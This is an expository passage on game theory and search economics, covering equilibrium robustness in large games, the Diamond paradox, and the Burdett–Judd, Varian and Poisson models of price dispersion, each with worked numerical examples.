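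The theorem covers games with finitely many actions and player types, in which each player's type is drawn independently. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend continuously on the proportions of opponents of each type who take each action. For any tolerance ε, the same constants A and B, with B less than 1, apply to a whole family of such games. In any equilibrium of a game in the family with m or more players, the probability that some player ever gets the chance to gain more than ε is at most A × B^m, under any of these changes to the rules.

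In Kalai's 2002 draft, people choose between two computers, I and M. Each person is equally likely to prefer either, and receives 0.1 for choosing their favourite plus 0.9 times the share of the others who make the same choice. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose their favourite. With two players this equilibrium is fragile, because a player who saw the other choose differently would want to switch. In a larger group, someone who likes I regrets choosing it only if more than 5/9 of the others have chosen M. The chance of that is about one in seven with 100 others and roughly one in 4,500 with 1,000.

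This exponential decline is consistent with the slow decline in the table, because Kalai fixes the size of the regret and asks how often it occurs. With 300 drivers, the travel times differ by more than five minutes on about three mornings in ten, and with 3,000, on about one morning in 800.

Kalai's proof first bounds regret among players who have seen everything, then turns to players who have seen only part. Partial information can cause more regret than full information. In Kalai's example, a parent who has left a child's car uninsured will probably never hear of an accident, but will regret the decision whenever the child is late home. Let ρ be the probability that, once all choices are known, some player could gain more than ε by revising theirs. Suppose a player with partial information expects to gain more than ε + ζ by revising. No gain can exceed 1, so, given this information, the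 probability that the player could actually gain more than ε must be greater than ζ. A player therefore receives such information with probability at most ρ/ζ, and the probability that any of the n players does is at most nρ/ζ. Since ρ shrinks exponentially as n grows, this bound still tends to zero.

Kalai shows that all exact equilibria of a finite game are robust, whether pure or mixed, symmetric or not. Chen and colleagues start from the large game, whose equilibrium strategy is usually not an exact equilibrium for any finite n. An economist who has solved only the large game needs the theorems of Chen and colleagues, while Kalai's is more useful to one who has solved the finite game but doubts that players move simultaneously.

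The conditions matter, as another example from the draft shows. One expert chooses a computer, and everybody else is paid only for matching the expert. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium for the others if they can't see the expert's choice, but if they can see it, about half of them want to change their own choice, whether there are ten or ten million of them. The continuity condition fails because one person's choice changes everyone's payoff, as in the example of the witnesses to a crime.

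Independence is just as important. *Large Games: Robustness and Stability* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) shows this with an example in which people choose whether to go out or stay at home. On average, a third of them want to go out only if fewer than half of the population does. The rest know whether tonight's television is good, and they go out if it is bad and stay at home if it is good. When it is good, at most about a third of the population goes out, so anyone in the first group who stayed at home regrets it. When it is bad, at least about two thirds go out, so anyone in the first group who went out regrets it. Adding people doesn't remove the regret, because the law of large numbers averages out independent randomness but not a shock that affects two thirds of the population at once.

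### Shops that follow their customers

General theorems seldom give the number of players needed for the idealised population to be a good approximation. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does so for games in which players choose positions and each prize goes to the nearest player. The standard example is shops that compete by location. Payoffs in these games jump when a shop moves just ahead of a rival, so results that rely on continuity don't apply directly.

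Suppose shops can open at three sites, which are the first choice of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the customers. Shops at the same site share its customers equally. With 12 shops, a split of 6, 4 and 2 gives each shop 1/12 of the trade, and any shop that moved would get less. A 13th shop does best at the biggest site, where it gets 1/14 of the trade instead of 1/15 or 1/18, and no shop would then gain by moving. More shops can be added one at a time in the same way, and the distribution of shops stays close to that of the customers.

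If the smallest site is the first choice of a fraction f of the customers, a pure equilibrium exists whenever there are at least 2/f shops, which is 12 in this example. With fewer shops, some games of this kind have no pure equilibrium. Symmetric mixed equilibria exist for any number of shops, n, and once n is large enough (about 344 here, taking natural logarithms), the probability of choosing each site is within 1/n of its share of customers. The distribution of shops in the pure equilibria approaches the same limit, also at a rate of 1/n. Núñez and Scarsini had already proved convergence for shop locations but did not give a rate.

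The 1/n rate applies to the mixed strategy, and the shops' actual locations vary more. With 400 shops, the probability of choosing the biggest site is within 0.25 percentage points of 50%, but the number of shops there has a standard deviation of 10, or 2.5% of all shops. Ten extra shops cut the takings of each shop at that site by about 5%. This loss is best measured as a percentage because each shop has only about 1/400 of the market, so any absolute loss looks negligible.

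The same theorem applies to forecasting contests in which the closest forecast wins. If many forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 70%, then in equilibrium about 70% of them forecast a 100% chance and the rest forecast 0%. An honest forecast of 70% can't win because, whether or not it rains, one of those extreme forecasts is closer to the outcome.

### Equilibria that exist only in the limit

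In all these games, the large version has finite counterparts with nearly the same outcome, but this is not true of every large game. Limits of finite-game equilibria are usually equilibria of the large game, and *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games* (2025) proves this even for games on networks. But a large game can also have equilibria that are not limits of finite-game equilibria.

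Carmona's simplest example is a game in which everyone picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and is paid the average. In any finite version, picking a higher number raises the average, so each player picks 10. In the large game, no single player can affect the average, so every choice is a best reply and every strategy profile is an equilibrium, including the symmetric one in which everyone picks 1.

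This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, which guarantee only an approximate equilibrium. With 300 players, one player who switches from 1 to 10 raises the average by 9/300, or 0.03, so the profile in which all pick 1 is an approximate equilibrium. It also leaves everybody with 1 when they could have had 10. The incentive to pick a higher number is tiny, but no other incentive offsets it, and in the large game it is zero.

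The same can happen in a market. In another of Carmona's examples, firms with no costs each produce a quantity between 0 and 2, and the price is 1 minus the average quantity. With n firms there is a unique equilibrium, in which each produces n/(n + 1) and the price is 1/(n + 1). In the large game, any pattern of production that averages 1 is an equilibrium, because the price is then zero and every quantity earns zero profit. Half of the firms could produce 2 and the rest nothing or, by the symmetrisation argument, every firm could choose 0 or 2 with equal probability. The large game therefore closely approximates the price when n is large, but it does not determine how much each firm produces.

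Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games*, find the problem in elections as well. If parties receive seats in proportion to votes and no single vote affects the result, it is an equilibrium for everyone to abstain, or for the supporters of each extreme party to vote for the other extreme party. To fix this, they assume each player believes that they alone carry a small weight, find the equilibria, and then let that weight shrink to zero. They call the limits of these equilibria strategic equilibria. In a strategic equilibrium, almost everyone votes for their favourite party, as long as the voters don't all have the same favourite.

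Carmona's earlier remedy is to keep only "limit equilibria", those that exact equilibria of finite games approach. The two-road game's equilibrium qualifies, because the exact probability in the finite game, (n − 2)/(3(n − 1)), converges to one third, as does the share of drivers on road a in the pure equilibria. If too large a share of drivers takes road a, it becomes noticeably slower, and the size of this penalty doesn't depend on the total number of drivers. The game of picking numbers has no such penalty, and its only incentive vanishes as the population grows.

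## Price dispersion among identical firms when buyers must search

The firms in Carmona's quantity game all sell at one market price, but real sellers of the same good often charge different prices. Stigler (1961) gives two examples in *The Economics of Information*. In February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet, after an average amount of haggling. In April 1953, bids to supply the US government with anthracite coal ranged from $15.46 to $18.92 a ton. Some dealers may have offered better service, but Stigler thought it "metaphysical, and fruitless" to insist that such differences explained all the variation in prices.

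Stigler's explanation starts with buyers who don't know what each seller charges and have to spend time finding out. Suppose half of the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. Buyers pay $2.50 on average if they ask one seller, $2.25 if they ask two, and $2.125 if they ask three. Each further quotation saves less than the one before, so a buyer should stop when the next one would save less than it costs to get.

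This explains why buyers accept different prices, but not why sellers set them. A seller who cut the price from $3 to $2.99 would win every buyer who held one other quotation of $3, so the split between $2 and $3 looks unstable. Stigler saw this problem and remarked that it wasn't evident that dealers with different prices could all earn the same rate of return. Economists worked out the buyers' side of the theory first, taking the spread of prices as given.

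### Diamond's result

In *A Model of Price Adjustment*, Diamond (1971) let the sellers choose their prices too, and the dispersion disappeared. There are many identical firms, and each buyer visits one shop per period, sees its price, and either buys or tries another shop in the next period. Within a finite time, every firm charges the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profits.

Suppose each buyer wants one unit, will pay up to £1 for it, and finds another visit as unpleasant as losing 5p. Every firm initially charges 60p. A firm that raises its price to 64p loses no customers, because a customer already in the shop won't spend 5p to save 4p. Every other firm can do the same, so 64p becomes the going price. A firm can then charge 68p without losing customers, and so on up to £1. A smaller search cost makes the steps smaller, but the price still rises to £1.

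A firm can't profit by charging less than the others either. Buyers don't know which shop is cheaper, so they are no more likely to visit it, and those who do would have paid more. Menzio and Trachter (2015), in *Equilibrium price dispersion with sequential search*, point out an odd discontinuity. If search is free, competition drives the price down to the firms' cost, but if search costs even a hundredth of a penny, firms charge the monopoly price.

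Diamond's proof doesn't need identical buyers. Each buyer has a cutoff, the highest price they will pay without trying another shop, and cutoffs can differ. As long as the lowest cutoff is below the monopoly price, no firm charges less than the lowest cutoff, since everybody already buys at that price. Buyers who leave without buying raise their cutoffs for the next shop by at least some minimum amount. Newcomers adjust theirs towards the cutoff that the last price would justify, which is above that price because buyers would accept a higher price to avoid searching for another period. The lowest cutoff therefore keeps rising, and Diamond shows that it can't level off below the monopoly price.

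The proof requires each shop to get the same share of visitors regardless of its past prices. Diamond thought that if a reputation for low prices brought in more visitors, the price would probably settle between cost and the monopoly level. That would still be a single price, so it would not explain the differences in Chevrolet prices.

### Buyers who compare quotations

*Equilibrium Price Dispersion* (Burdett and Judd, 1983) keeps the firms and buyers identical but changes how the buyers search. In its example, a buyer has to write to firms to learn their prices. A reply takes a week, delivery takes another week, and the buyer needs the good in two weeks. The buyer can't wait for one reply before writing the next letter, so must decide at the start how many to send. Each letter costs c. The buyer takes the cheapest offer if it is no higher than a reservation price p*, the most that anyone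 will pay.

Each firm can produce any quantity at a constant cost of r per unit and chooses one price. Burdett and Judd write F(p) for the proportion of firms that charge p or less. Buyers know F but not which firm charges which price, so each quotation is a random draw from F. In large-game terms, F is an action distribution, so it does not specify whether a firm has a fixed price or picks one at random.

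The paper refers only to a large number of firms and buyers, but a footnote gives the intended limit. There are N firms and μN² buyers, each of whom wants 1/N of a unit. If the buyers choose firms at random, a firm gets μN buyers on average and sells μ units. With μ = 1, a firm's sales typically vary around that average by about 10% when there are 100 firms and by about 1% when there are 10,000. In the limit, demand per firm is exactly μ.

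In Peters's limit for job applications, the number of applicants at each firm remains random. Burdett and Judd remove that randomness by letting the number of customers per firm grow while each customer buys less. This step was probably unnecessary, because with constant unit costs, a firm that maximises expected profit needs to consider only its average sales.

### Why the prices must spread out

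Suppose for now that half of the buyers get one quotation and half get two. Let the cost r be zero, the reservation price £1, and the number of buyers 100 for every firm. An average firm then hears from 50 buyers who have asked nobody else and from 100 who have also asked one rival. (There are only 50 comparing buyers per firm, but each of them writes to two firms.)

The formula for F in Dentler's lecture notes, *Price Dispersion in Search Markets* (2026), omits this double counting, so it is correct only if the shares refer to the enquiries a firm receives and not to buyers. Half of the buyers here have one quotation, but they send only a third of the enquiries.

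The first step is to show that no positive fraction of firms can charge the same price above cost. Suppose a tenth of the firms charged 60p. Each of them would tie with a rival for 10 of its 100 comparing customers and win about half of those. A firm that cut its price to 59.9p would win all 10, gaining about five sales worth nearly £3. It would lose a tenth of a penny on each of its other sales, or at most 15p in total.

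This undercutting can't push every price down to cost. If it did, all firms would earn nothing, and any one of them could charge £1, keep the 50 customers who have no other quotation, and make £50.

The range of prices cannot have a gap either. If no firm charged between 50p and 60p, a firm at 50p could raise its price to just under 60p without losing a sale. The range must also reach £1. The firm with the highest price loses every buyer who compares prices, so it sells only to the 50 buyers who have no alternative, and its most profitable price is the most they will pay.

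The firm at £1 makes £50, and in equilibrium every other firm must make the same. A firm that charges p sells to its 50 captive customers and to those of its 100 comparing customers whose other quotation is higher, a share of 1 − F(p). With p in pounds, the equal-profit condition is

p × [50 + 100(1 − F(p))] = 50, and so F(p) = (3p − 1)/(2p).

F reaches zero at p = 1/3, so prices run from about 33p to £1.

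| Price | Share of firms that charge less | Comparing customers won | Total sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.333 | 0 | 100 | 150 | £50 |
| £0.40 | 1/4 | 75 | 125 | £50 |
| £0.50 | 1/2 | 50 | 100 | £50 |
| £0.667 | 3/4 | 25 | 75 | £50 |
| £1.00 | 1 | 0 | 50 | £50 |

The cheapest firm charges a third of the most expensive firm's price and sells three times as much. Prices are concentrated towards the bottom of the range. Half of the firms charge less than 50p, and the mean price is (ln 3)/2, or about £0.549.

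The same steps work for any cost, any reservation price and any share q of buyers with one quotation, as long as q is strictly between 0 and 1 and the rest get two:

F(p) = 1 − [q/(2(1 − q))] × (p* − p)/(p − r).

The lowest price is r + (p* − r) × q/(2 − q). Burdett and Judd prove that, for a given q, this is the only distribution at which no firm wants to change its price.

The equal-profit condition is the indifference condition of the two-road game applied to prices. A price becomes less profitable as more firms undercut it.

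The number of buyers per firm does not appear in the formula for F. If setting up a firm costs £25, for example, new firms enter until there are 50 buyers per firm, and each firm's profit falls from £50 to £25. Prices do not change, because they depend on how many buyers compare prices, not on the number of firms.

### Why some buyers ask once and others twice

Burdett and Judd then let buyers decide how many letters to send. Prices can differ between firms only if identical buyers make different choices. If every buyer sent one letter, none could compare prices, and all firms would charge £1. If every buyer sent two or more, the firm with the highest price would sell nothing, and undercutting would bring every price down to cost. Buyers would then have no reason to pay for a second letter, because all prices would be the same.

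With dispersed prices, then, some buyers must send one letter and others more than one. Each extra quotation saves a buyer less than the one before, so a buyer can be indifferent between at most two numbers of letters, which must be consecutive. Since some buyers send one letter, the others must send two.

In the example, a buyer with one quotation pays £0.549 on average, and a buyer with two pays £0.451. The second quotation therefore saves £(ln 3 − 1), or about £0.099, and a third would save only another £0.039. If a letter costs £0.099, every buyer is willing to send one or two, but none wants to send three. The buyers can divide into two fixed groups, one sending one letter and the other sending two, or each buyer can toss a coin to decide.

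To find every dispersed equilibrium, we need the value of a second quotation for any q. With a cost of zero and a reservation price of £1, it is

V(q) = q ln((2 − q)/q) / (2(1 − q)²) − q/(1 − q).

The expected saving from a second quote is close to zero when almost all buyers compare prices, because most prices are then near cost, and when almost none do, because most are then near £1. Between these extremes it rises to a single peak of about £0.104, where 36.5% of buyers get only one quote.

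An equilibrium needs V(q) = c. If a letter costs more than the peak, no q satisfies this and prices can't be dispersed. If it costs less, two values of q do. At a cost of £0.099, the second one is about 24.5%. (For other costs and reservation prices, the ceiling is about 10.4% of the difference between p* and r.)

Whatever a letter costs, there is also an equilibrium in which every firm charges £1. Buyers have no reason to compare identical prices, so a firm that cut its price would attract no extra customers. The market therefore has three equilibria when a letter costs £0.099.

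| | Every buyer asks once | 50% ask once | 24.5% ask once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | £1 | £0.333 | £0.140 |
| Mean price charged | £1 | £0.549 | £0.319 |
| Average price paid | £1 | £0.500 | £0.245 |
| Average price paid by a buyer, plus own letters | £1.099 | £0.648 | £0.418 |

The last row is the same for every buyer within an equilibrium, whether they send one letter or two.

It also shows a problem with the monopoly equilibrium. Buyers who value the good at exactly £1 would rather stay at home than spend £1.099 on it. Burdett and Judd deal with this by reinterpreting p* as the monopoly price for buyers who would still get enough benefit at that price to cover the cost of the first letter. Moraga-González, Sándor and Wildenbeest (2016), in *Nonsequential Search Equilibrium with Search Cost Heterogeneity*, don't make this assumption, and in their model the monopoly equilibrium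 disappears.

When search becomes cheaper, the average price paid falls in one dispersed equilibrium and rises in the other. Suppose the cost of a letter falls from £0.099 to £0.01. For buyers to remain indifferent about sending a second letter, prices must move closer together, either near firms' cost or near £1. In one equilibrium, the share of buyers who ask once falls from 24.5% to about 0.5%, and the average price paid falls to half a penny. In the other, the share rises from 50% to about 97%, and the average price paid rises to 97p. The model therefore doesn't determine whether the average price will rise or fall unless there is a further reason to expect one of the equilibria, for example that it would survive if firms and buyers adjusted by trial and error.

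The ambiguity may come from assuming that all buyers have the same search cost. Moraga-González and colleagues let the cost vary from buyer to buyer, from almost nothing upwards. Each buyer then has a best number of quotations to request, so almost nobody needs to be indifferent between two numbers and randomise. They prove that an equilibrium with dispersed prices always exists. They prove uniqueness only for two firms and one family of cost distributions, but their simulations suggest that it holds more generally.

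In their model, the number of firms does affect prices. If search costs are similar across buyers, more firms mean lower average prices. If search costs differ widely, more firms can mean higher prices, because buyers who compare many sellers become hard to win and firms focus on those who compare only a few.

### Fixed prices and random prices

With a continuum of firms numbered from 0 to 1, it makes no difference to buyers whether firm i always charges £1/(3 − 2i) or every firm draws its price at random from F.

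With a finite number of firms, the two versions come apart. The random version carries over exactly, even to a market with two firms. A firm's expected sales still depend on the chance that a single rival's price is higher, which is still 1 − F(p), and each quotation is still a random draw from F. (Unlike a car, which slows its own road, a firm's price has no effect on the quotations it competes with.)

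With a finite number of firms, fixed prices are only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose 100 firms charge £1/(3 − 2i), with i evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and there are still 100 buyers per firm. Each firm makes exactly £50. Any firm except the most expensive could make about £51 by raising its price to just below £1, where it would still win the occasional buyer who compares it with the most expensive firm. No other price change would gain a firm more, so the most any firm can gain is about 2%, or about 0.2% with 1,000 firms. Two firms with fixed and known prices could gain far more by changing them, which is one reason why models of a few competing shops have the shops vary their prices from week to week.

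### Search with an uncertain number of quotations

In the letters model, buyers end up with different information by choice. Burdett and Judd also studied a version, which they call noisy search, in which the differences arise by chance. A buyer pays c for a newspaper that contains one or more firms' prices. After reading it, the buyer can take the lowest price seen so far or buy another newspaper. They find that the outcome depends on the probability q that a newspaper contains exactly one price.

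If q is 1, buyers see one price at a time, and in the only equilibrium all firms charge Diamond's monopoly price. If q is 0, every newspaper lists at least two prices, and in the only equilibrium all firms charge a price equal to cost, even though a buyer may see just two of the many prices in the market. For any q in between, there is exactly one equilibrium, with dispersed prices.

The upper end of the price range now depends on the cost of search, because a buyer who sees only a very high price can buy another newspaper. Call the highest price in the market h. As in the letters model, the average price paid is r + q(h − r). A buyer whose newspaper contains only the price h would therefore expect to save (1 − q)(h − r) by buying another. The dearest firm can raise its price until that saving equals c, which gives

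h = r + c/(1 − q),

unless this is above p*, in which case h = p*. If production costs nothing, newspapers cost 10p and half of them contain two prices, prices run from about 7p to 20p. Nobody buys a second newspaper, but the possibility of doing so keeps the top price at 20p and not £1.

In this version, lowering the search cost never raises prices, and as the search cost goes to zero, all prices approach the cost of production. This removes both Diamond's discontinuity and the multiple equilibria of the letters model.

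Both versions need some buyers to see two prices before they can stop searching. Menzio and Trachter call this assumption "quite strong". Letting buyers return to a shop they visited earlier isn't enough, because at Diamond's monopoly price they would buy from the first shop and never see a second price.

Menzio and Trachter get dispersion without the assumption by adding one large seller that buyers meet more often than any small one. A low price at the large seller gives buyers a reason to leave a small one, so the small sellers want to price just low enough to keep them, while the large seller wants to price just low enough to draw them away. In the only equilibrium, the large seller picks its price at random and the small sellers charge a range of prices. But the sellers are no longer identical, because one is large enough to affect how all buyers search.

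### Wages

The model also applies to wages, with the signs reversed. In the *Wage Dispersion* version (Guerrieri), workers sample several wage offers and take the highest, and in the monopoly equilibrium every employer pays just enough to make work as good as unemployment. Unlike car buyers, workers usually stay in the market after accepting an offer, which creates a second source of wage dispersion.

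Burdett and Mortensen (1998), in *Wage Differentials, Employer Size, and Unemployment*, study a continuum of employers who each set a permanent wage and a continuum of workers who receive offers one at a time. They find a unique equilibrium, in which wages differ even if all workers and all employers are identical, as long as workers keep searching while employed. An employed worker who receives an offer compares two wages, so an employer who pays slightly more than a rival can hire away the rival's workers.

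In a simple example, each worker produces 1 per period and unemployment pays 0. Employed and unemployed workers receive job offers at the same rate, and jobs end at random at that rate too. Half of the workforce is then unemployed at any time (the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not realism).

The lowest-paying employer pays 0, since an unemployed worker loses nothing by accepting. It can recruit only from the unemployed, and it loses workers when jobs end and whenever they get another offer. The highest-paying employer can recruit from everybody, twice as many people, and it loses workers half as fast because nobody leaves for a better offer. It therefore has four times as many workers. For the two employers to make the same profit, the highest-paying one must earn a quarter as much per worker, so it pays 3/4.

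Applying the same condition to every wage w in between gives the share of employers who pay w or less:

F(w) = 2(1 − √(1 − w)).

The median offer is 7/16, or about 0.44. Workers get more than the monopoly outcome of zero, but no employer pays them the full value of what they produce.

In this equilibrium, employers who pay more are larger, although they are no more productive. Guerrieri reports that about 70% of the difference in pay between large and small employers comes from firms paying identical workers differently. This fits the model, but it also fits models in which large employers pay more for another reason, such as the difficulty of monitoring staff.

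### When extra sales cost more

All of these models assume that a firm can serve one more customer, or employ one more worker, on the same terms as the last. In *Search Theory of Imperfect Competition with Decreasing Returns to Scale*, Menzio changes Burdett and Judd's model so that each additional unit costs more to produce than the last.

The equilibrium is still unique, but its form depends on how hard it is for buyers to find several sellers. If it is hard enough, prices spread smoothly over a range, as they do with constant costs. If it is somewhat easier, a positive share of firms charge the lowest price and the other firms' prices are spread out above it. If it is easier still, every firm charges the same price.

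The undercutting argument shows why constant costs matter. The firm that cut its price from 60p to 59.9p gained because it sold five extra units, which brought in nearly £3 and cost nothing to supply. If those units had cost 60p each, it would have had no reason to attract the extra customers and could have kept charging the same price as its rivals.

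## Sales and price competition for poorly informed buyers

A shop that can serve extra customers cheaply has a reason to undercut its rivals if some buyers will notice the lower price. In *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980), some buyers know every shop's price, while others know only the price at the shop they visit.

### Three shops and a newspaper

Suppose a town has three identical shops that sell the same good. Every buyer wants one unit and will pay up to £1 for it. The 300 informed buyers read the advertisements in the weekly newspaper and go to the cheapest shop. Uninformed buyers walk into a shop at random, 100 to each shop, and buy there at any price up to £1. Each shop pays rent, but supplying an extra unit costs it nothing.

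Varian looks for a symmetric equilibrium, in which each shop draws a new price every week from the same distribution F. No single price can have positive probability, because a shop could win every tie at that price by charging slightly less. Burdett and Judd's firms can't bunch at one price for the same reason. If both rivals charge more than p, which has probability (1 − F(p))², a shop that charges p sells to all the informed buyers and to its own 100 uninformed ones. Otherwise it sells only to its 100 uninformed buyers.

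A shop that charges £1 is never the cheapest, so it takes £100. Every other price in use must bring in the same amount on average:

p × [100 + 300(1 − F(p))²] = 100, and so F(p) = 1 − √((1 − p)/(3p)).

Prices run from 25p to £1, and half are below 57p. A shop charging 40p, for example, has an even chance of being the cheapest, so on average it sells 250 units and takes £100.

With n shops, U uninformed buyers per shop, I informed buyers in total and a maximum price of r, the formula becomes

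F(p) = 1 − [U(r − p)/(Ip)]^(1/(n − 1)),

and the lowest price is rU/(U + I). The number of shops matters here, unlike in Burdett and Judd's model, because an informed buyer compares all n prices and not just two.

Shops charge high and low prices more often than middling ones. In the example, a price falls between 25p and 35p about 21% of the time and between 90p and £1 about 19% of the time, but between 70p and 80p only 9% of the time. Varian's explanation is that a shop would like to charge informed buyers a low price and uninformed buyers a high one. It has to charge everyone the same, so it alternates. Varian thought this looked like the behaviour of Sears and Montgomery Ward, two American chains that sold appliances at the regular price much of the time, sometimes cut it by as much as a quarter, and rarely charged anything in between. (With only two shops, the model doesn't produce this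 pattern. The higher the price, the less often they charge it.)

Uninformed buyers pay about 60p on average and informed buyers about 40p. Reading the newspaper therefore saves a buyer about 21p, and we can let buyers decide whether to read it. They become informed if reading it bothers them less than losing 21p would. If everyone wanted to read it, there would be no equilibrium, because shops with no captive customers would undercut one another until they couldn't pay the rent.

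The market can also determine the number of shops. If the rent is £100 a week, a shop needs 100 uninformed buyers to break even, so a town with 200 of them has two shops and a town with 300 has three. Going from two to three shops raises the average price from 46p to 60p for uninformed buyers and from 36p to 40p for informed ones. A price cut is less likely to beat two rivals than one, so shops cut their prices less often.

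Varian reaches the same conclusion about the uninformed buyers but also concludes that informed buyers gain when there are more uninformed ones. This second conclusion is wrong because the formula for the lowest price omits a factor of n. In Varian's two-shop example, the formula implies that informed buyers pay 31p on average, although no shop ever charges less than 50p. The correct average is 61p.

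### Shops that differ and shops that vary

Earlier models had mostly explained what Varian calls spatial price dispersion, in which some shops are always cheaper than others. In Salop and Stiglitz's 1977 model, for example, some shops permanently charge a low price, while others charge a high price and rely on uninformed customers. Varian found it implausible that this could last if people learn from experience, since they would find out which shops were expensive and stop going there.

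In temporal price dispersion, each shop varies its price over time. A customer who found the cheapest shop last week has learned nothing about which will be cheapest this week, so prices can stay dispersed for years even if customers remember past prices.

With only a few shops, fixed prices are also unstable. If the three shops permanently charged 40p, 60p and £1, the cheapest could raise its price to 59p and keep all its customers, and then the 60p shop would want to undercut it.

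In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1992) point out that Varian's argument about learning lies outside his model, in which everyone acts once. They also show that the model has equilibria in which some shops charge more than others on average.

### Equilibria with a shop that doesn't compete

In one such equilibrium, shop 3 charges £1 every week and sells only to its 100 uninformed customers. Shops 1 and 2 compete for the informed buyers as if shop 3 didn't exist, with F(p) = 1 − (1 − p)/(3p). Each of them takes £100 on average at any price from 25p to £1. Shop 3 also takes £100 and can't do better by cutting its price. If it charged 50p, it would have to beat two rivals who are both discounting heavily, and would take only £67 on average.

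There is a continuum of equilibria between this one and the symmetric one, with one equilibrium for each price x between 25p and £1. Below x, all three shops use Varian's distribution. Shop 3 never charges between x and £1, and charges £1 with the remaining probability. If x is 57p, it charges £1 half of the time. Shops 1 and 2 adjust their distributions above x so that they still take £100 at every price.

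With two shops the equilibrium is unique. Shop 1 is indifferent between prices only if the probability that all its rivals charge more than p takes a particular value at each p. If it has one rival, this condition determines the rival's whole price distribution. If it has two, the condition determines only the product of two probabilities, so one rival can tend to charge more than the other. Baye and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium at least two shops must randomise over the full range of prices.

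The shops earn the same profit in all these equilibria, but the average prices buyers pay differ from one equilibrium to another. When shop 3 always charges £1, uninformed buyers pay 64p on average instead of 60p, and informed buyers pay 36p instead of 40p.

Baye and colleagues choose between the equilibria by letting the uninformed buyers decide which shop to visit. These buyers decide while the shops are setting their prices, so they can't see the prices, but in equilibrium they correctly anticipate how each shop behaves. Informed buyers then see the prices and choose a shop. For simplicity, the shops have no costs.

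If 100 uninformed buyers went to each shop and shop 3 always charged £1, its customers would rather go to shop 1, where they would pay 46p on average. The same problem arises in every asymmetric equilibrium, because one can always rank the shops. If two shops behave differently, one is at least as likely as the other to charge more than any given amount, and more likely for some amounts.

An uneven split of the uninformed buyers is not an equilibrium either. Suppose 50 of them go to shop 1, 100 to shop 2 and 150 to shop 3. Shop 1 has the fewest uninformed customers, so it loses least by cutting its price and discounts the most. Shop 2 discounts less, and shop 3 always charges £1. The uninformed customers of shops 2 and 3 would therefore prefer shop 1, which leaves an even split with symmetric pricing as the only equilibrium.

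This supports Varian's intuition, but it requires uninformed buyers to know how each shop usually prices, even if they don't know what it is charging this week. That may be true of local residents, but tourists can't avoid an expensive shop if they don't know its reputation. The assumption about costs also matters. Baye and colleagues note that if large shops have a big enough cost advantage, there are other equilibria in which one shop takes the whole market.

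### Buyers who compare exactly two prices

Johnen and Ronayne (2021), in *The only Dance in Town*, found a simpler condition that rules out the asymmetric equilibria. They allow any mixture of buyers who know one, two, three or more prices, with each buyer's prices coming from randomly selected firms. As long as some buyers know only one price and others know more, the equilibrium is unique if and only if some buyers know exactly two.

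To see why, add 60 buyers to the example who each compare two shops, with 20 for each pair of shops. Suppose again that shop 3 always charges £1. Shop 1 can now charge slightly less than £1 and be sure of selling to the 20 buyers who compare it with shop 3. It can therefore make nearly £120, so it must make at least that much at every price it uses, including its lowest. But shop 3 could then charge slightly less than the lowest price in the market, sell to everyone who sees its price, and also make nearly £120, which is more than the £100 it makes by charging £1.

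In the original example, every informed buyer who saw shop 3's price of £1 also saw both other shops' prices, so shop 3's high price helped shop 1 only if shop 1 also undercut shop 2.

The new symmetric equilibrium satisfies

p × [100 + 40(1 − F(p)) + 300(1 − F(p))²] = 100.

The 40 buyers are those who compare a given shop with one other shop. As their number shrinks to zero, the prices approach Varian's, but the asymmetric equilibria disappear as soon as there are any such buyers. Johnen and Ronayne conclude that only the symmetric equilibrium is robust to small changes in how buyers behave.

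This is true of exact equilibria, but a handful of buyers have little effect on a shop's incentives. With one two-price buyer for each pair of shops, shop 3 would gain only 50p on its £100 by giving up its fixed price, and the other shops would gain even less by changing theirs. The lopsided arrangement would still be an approximate equilibrium, and a shop might well not bother to change.

The condition matters more where many people compare two prices, which seems to be common. Johnen and Ronayne's 2019 working paper cites a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, which found that about 45% of mortgage borrowers seriously considered one lender, 40% two and 10% three.

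The result also explains why Varian's model has a unique equilibrium when there are two shops, since an informed buyer then compares exactly two prices. Burdett and Judd's buyers, who ask for one or two quotations, also meet the condition, so for a given mixture of buyers their market has only one pricing equilibrium, even with finitely many firms.

### Sellers who don't know how many rivals they have

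Price dispersion doesn't require uninformed buyers. *Poisson Price Dispersion* (Halevy and Milchtaich, 2005) models a market in which every buyer sees every price, but sellers must set their prices before they know how many rivals they have. The paper's example is people who sell a house because they are divorcing or leaving town, and who have to put an asking price in the weekend newspaper before they know what else will be for sale.

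Suppose there is one buyer, who will pay up to £1, and the number of sellers has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. Each seller has one unit, which costs nothing. The buyer takes the cheapest offer. A seller who asks £1 sells only if nobody else is selling, which has probability e^(−2), or about 13.5%, so the expected profit is 13.5p.

When the number of sellers in a market each week follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two, a seller in that market also expects to have two rivals. Excluding the seller from the count lowers the expected number by one, but a seller is more likely to be in the market in a week with many sellers than in a week with few, which raises it by one.

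Let N(p) be the average number of sellers who ask less than p. A seller who asks p succeeds if there are no cheaper rivals, which has probability e^(−N(p)). The equal-profit condition is

p × e^(−N(p)) = e^(−2), and so N(p) = 2 + ln p.

Prices start at 13.5p, and on average half the sellers ask less than 37p. Halevy and Milchtaich prove that this is the only equilibrium distribution.

The prices that appear in the newspaper are Poisson whether each potential seller has a fixed price or draws one at random from the same distribution. A seller doesn't know which rivals will be present, so fixed prices are an exact equilibrium even in a market with an average of two sellers, unlike in the finite version of Burdett and Judd's model.

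With more buyers, prices depend on the balance between buyers and sellers. If there are ten buyers and an average of ten sellers, prices start at 46p. On average, six sellers ask less than 50p, two ask between 50p and 65p, and fewer than one asks more than 80p. With only eight buyers, prices start at 22p.

In a balanced market, the lowest price approaches 50p as the market grows, but small imbalances still matter. With 100 buyers, raising the average number of sellers from 100 to 101 cuts each seller's expected profit by 8%.

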